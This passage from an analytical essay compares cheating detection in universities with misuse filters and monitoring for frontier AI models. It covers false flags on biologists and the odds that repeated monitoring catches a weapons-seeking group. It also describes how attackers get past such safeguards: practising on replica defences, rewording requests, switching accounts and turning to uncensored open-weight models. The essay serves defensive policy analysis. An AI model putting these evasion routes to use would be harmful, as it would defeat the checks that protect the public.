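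Attackers can still practise without access to the real system. Redwood Research wants its testers to build a copy of the defences from open models and experiment on it, and real attackers could do the same. Practice helps most against filters that have learned only what past attacks looked like. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that specialised filters flagged text that resembled known attacks but missed harmful requests in unfamiliar formats, while large general-purpose models did better. Text-matching software has much the same trouble with paraphrased text. A filter that understands the request should be harder to fool with new wording, although it costs more to run.

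AI companies can also respond faster than universities to new ways of evading detection. A university may wait months for a vendor to update its detector, while an AI company that learns of a new method can retrain its own filter and check recent conversations for it.

### False flags fall on legitimate users

Detection errors fall disproportionately on certain groups, and this lesson carries over fully to frontier AI. The AI-text detectors of 2023 made most of their mistakes on essays by non-native English speakers. Misuse filters similarly make many of their mistakes on requests from biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

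A low average rate of false flags can hide a high rate in one subject. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless conversations, and all of those flags fall on the 1% that concern biology. The filter then wrongly flags one in ten harmless biology conversations, and a biologist who uses the model every day would find the model barely usable.

In the study of hijacked agents, when attacks made up 2% of runs, the detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company that tests its filter on general chat will therefore overestimate how well it works on the subjects that matter most.

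Overall scores can be misleading too. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), AI models looked for dishonest employees in a simulated company. Two models got the same overall score, but one had a false-alarm rate of 2% on ordinary activity and the other 81%. The first referred three people for investigation and the second 41. The paper calls a model that reaches its verdicts by reviewing everyone "a review system" rather than a detector.

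When a detector is wrong, giving the user an answer from a weaker model usually does less harm than accusing a student of cheating, but reporting the user to the police for planning violence could be worse than failing a student's essay.

### Redesign also leaks

Measures that change incentives can fail even when no detector is involved, and this lesson partly carries over to frontier AI. A student in a supervised exam can get answers from an accomplice through an earpiece. Similarly, an applicant can lie to get vetted access, and someone who wants synthetic DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

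But schools and universities control much more of the setting than AI companies do. Fortune (2025) describes a Californian high school teacher who decides where his students work, so he now has them do most of their writing in class, where he can watch and lock their screens. An AI company doesn't run the hospital network that a user might attack or the inbox where a scam arrives, so other organisations have to make most of the changes to those settings.

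A properly repaired software flaw stays repaired, whereas lecturers have to supervise every new exam. But Rescorla expects attackers with similar AI tools to find many of the same flaws and exploit them before defenders can install the patches.

Defences outside the AI model can still rely on detection. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which can check the link that the AI model didn't have. These detectors still do worse when their targets are rare. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a test of software that identifies phishing websites, every model did worse as the share of phishing sites fell. The lowest share tested was 0.05%, or one site in 2,000, and attempts to build weapons with AI are surely much rarer than that.

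### Teaching the rules helps those who break them unknowingly

Explaining the rules mainly helps people who break them by mistake, and this lesson carries over fully to frontier AI. Dee and Jacob's online tutorial probably reduced plagiarism because many of their students had been careless or confused about what counted. Some AI users are in the same position. A student learning about computer security might not realise that he needs permission before testing a stranger's server, and an explanation next to the refusal could stop him. But explaining the rules is unlikely to prevent serious misuse, because someone writing ransomware, for example, already knows that it is illegal.

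Even for students, knowing a rule isn't always enough to make them follow it. Times Higher Education reports a spring 2023 survey in which 51% said they would keep using AI if their instructors or institutions prohibited it.

Personal warnings may be more useful than lessons. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that ChatGPT may warn people who seek child sexual abuse material, and that repeated violations may lead to permanent removal. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says the aim is to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. These warnings resemble the messages that told students a teacher had noticed their cheating, after which the students cheated much less.

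The student results might carry over to people who act on impulse and have an account they don't want to lose, but are unlikely to carry over to professionals, who expect to lose accounts and keep spares. For professionals, a warning is mainly a sign to switch accounts.

### The case that filtering is a losing race

Rescorla argues against relying on filters because users can phrase a request in endless ways, so filters will always make some mistakes, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until a version gets through. He also notes that an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't need to reword anything, because uncensored versions of popular models are already easy to find, and no one can recall a model after its developer has published it.

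Even perfect filters on every hosted model would only push well-funded attackers to models slightly behind the best. Rescorla wants governments and companies to focus on the later stages of an attack, for example by securing hospital and power-system software and restricting the materials needed for weapons.

The point about rewording is weaker than it used to be, at least for some subjects. Anthropic's paid testers never got full answers to all eight of their questions past its newest weapons filter. The point about open-weight models is much stronger, because better filters on hosted models don't address it.

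If safeguards push attackers to other models, how much that matters depends on whether their task needs the best model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues against blanket rules on where to put safeguards, because some belong in the model and some outside it.

Filters that attackers will eventually defeat can still give defenders time to repair software. That time helps less if attackers stay ahead of defenders in the short term, as Rescorla expects, but giving attackers the best models immediately would leave defenders worse off.

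### The case that the university analogy misleads

Most of the university evidence concerns a single judgement of a finished piece of work. Redwood Research's proposal shows how different the result can be when an offender needs help many times. Suppose a group needs 100 answers from an AI model to make a biological weapon, and the company's monitoring catches only 5% of dangerous requests. No university would buy a detector that missed 95% of cheating. But the company needs to catch the group only once:

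**chance of getting caught = 1 − (1 − share of requests caught)^(number of requests)**

| Dangerous requests needed | Chance of getting caught at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

In the proposal, users of the biology service would have to prove their identity, perhaps with a passport, so that a banned user couldn't simply return under another name. Experts would read the most suspicious requests. If they found evidence of an attempt to make a weapon, the company would ban the user and tell the FBI.

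Experts are essential because repeated checks also flag honest people. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, a biologist who sends 100 harmless requests has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), which draws on discussions with people who work in trust and safety, also finds that this work depends on slow investigations by experts.

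The 99.4% figure holds only if each request has an independent 5% chance of being caught. An attacker who finds one disguise that reliably gets past the monitoring can use it 100 times, and his overall risk may be little higher than for a single request. Redwood Research hopes to prevent this by varying the checks. The calculation also assumes that the company can link the requests. If they come from 100 accounts with no visible connection, catching five requests doesn't stop the project, and the attacker can send those five again from new accounts.

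The risk also grows with the number of groups. If 200 groups tried, each with a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. Redwood Research proposes closing the service or greatly strengthening the monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to make such weapons with the company's models. It accepts that this plan would do nothing about open models, and that the odds are much less favourable if a group needs only a few very good answers.

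For hacking, Redwood Research thought a company could tolerate many more missed requests. Tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI would mainly make their work cheaper, and a company might keep the damage below $100 million even if it missed as many as 100,000 criminal requests. That estimate dates from the time of GPT-4, and each missed request could do far more damage now that a single model can write working attacks for hundreds of known flaws.

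The university analogy is therefore most misleading for a service whose operator knows who the customers are and whose dangerous uses require long conversations. A weak detector that would be useless for checking essays can work well on such a service. The analogy is a better guide to anonymous chatbots, where an offender can start again with a new account and may need only one answer.
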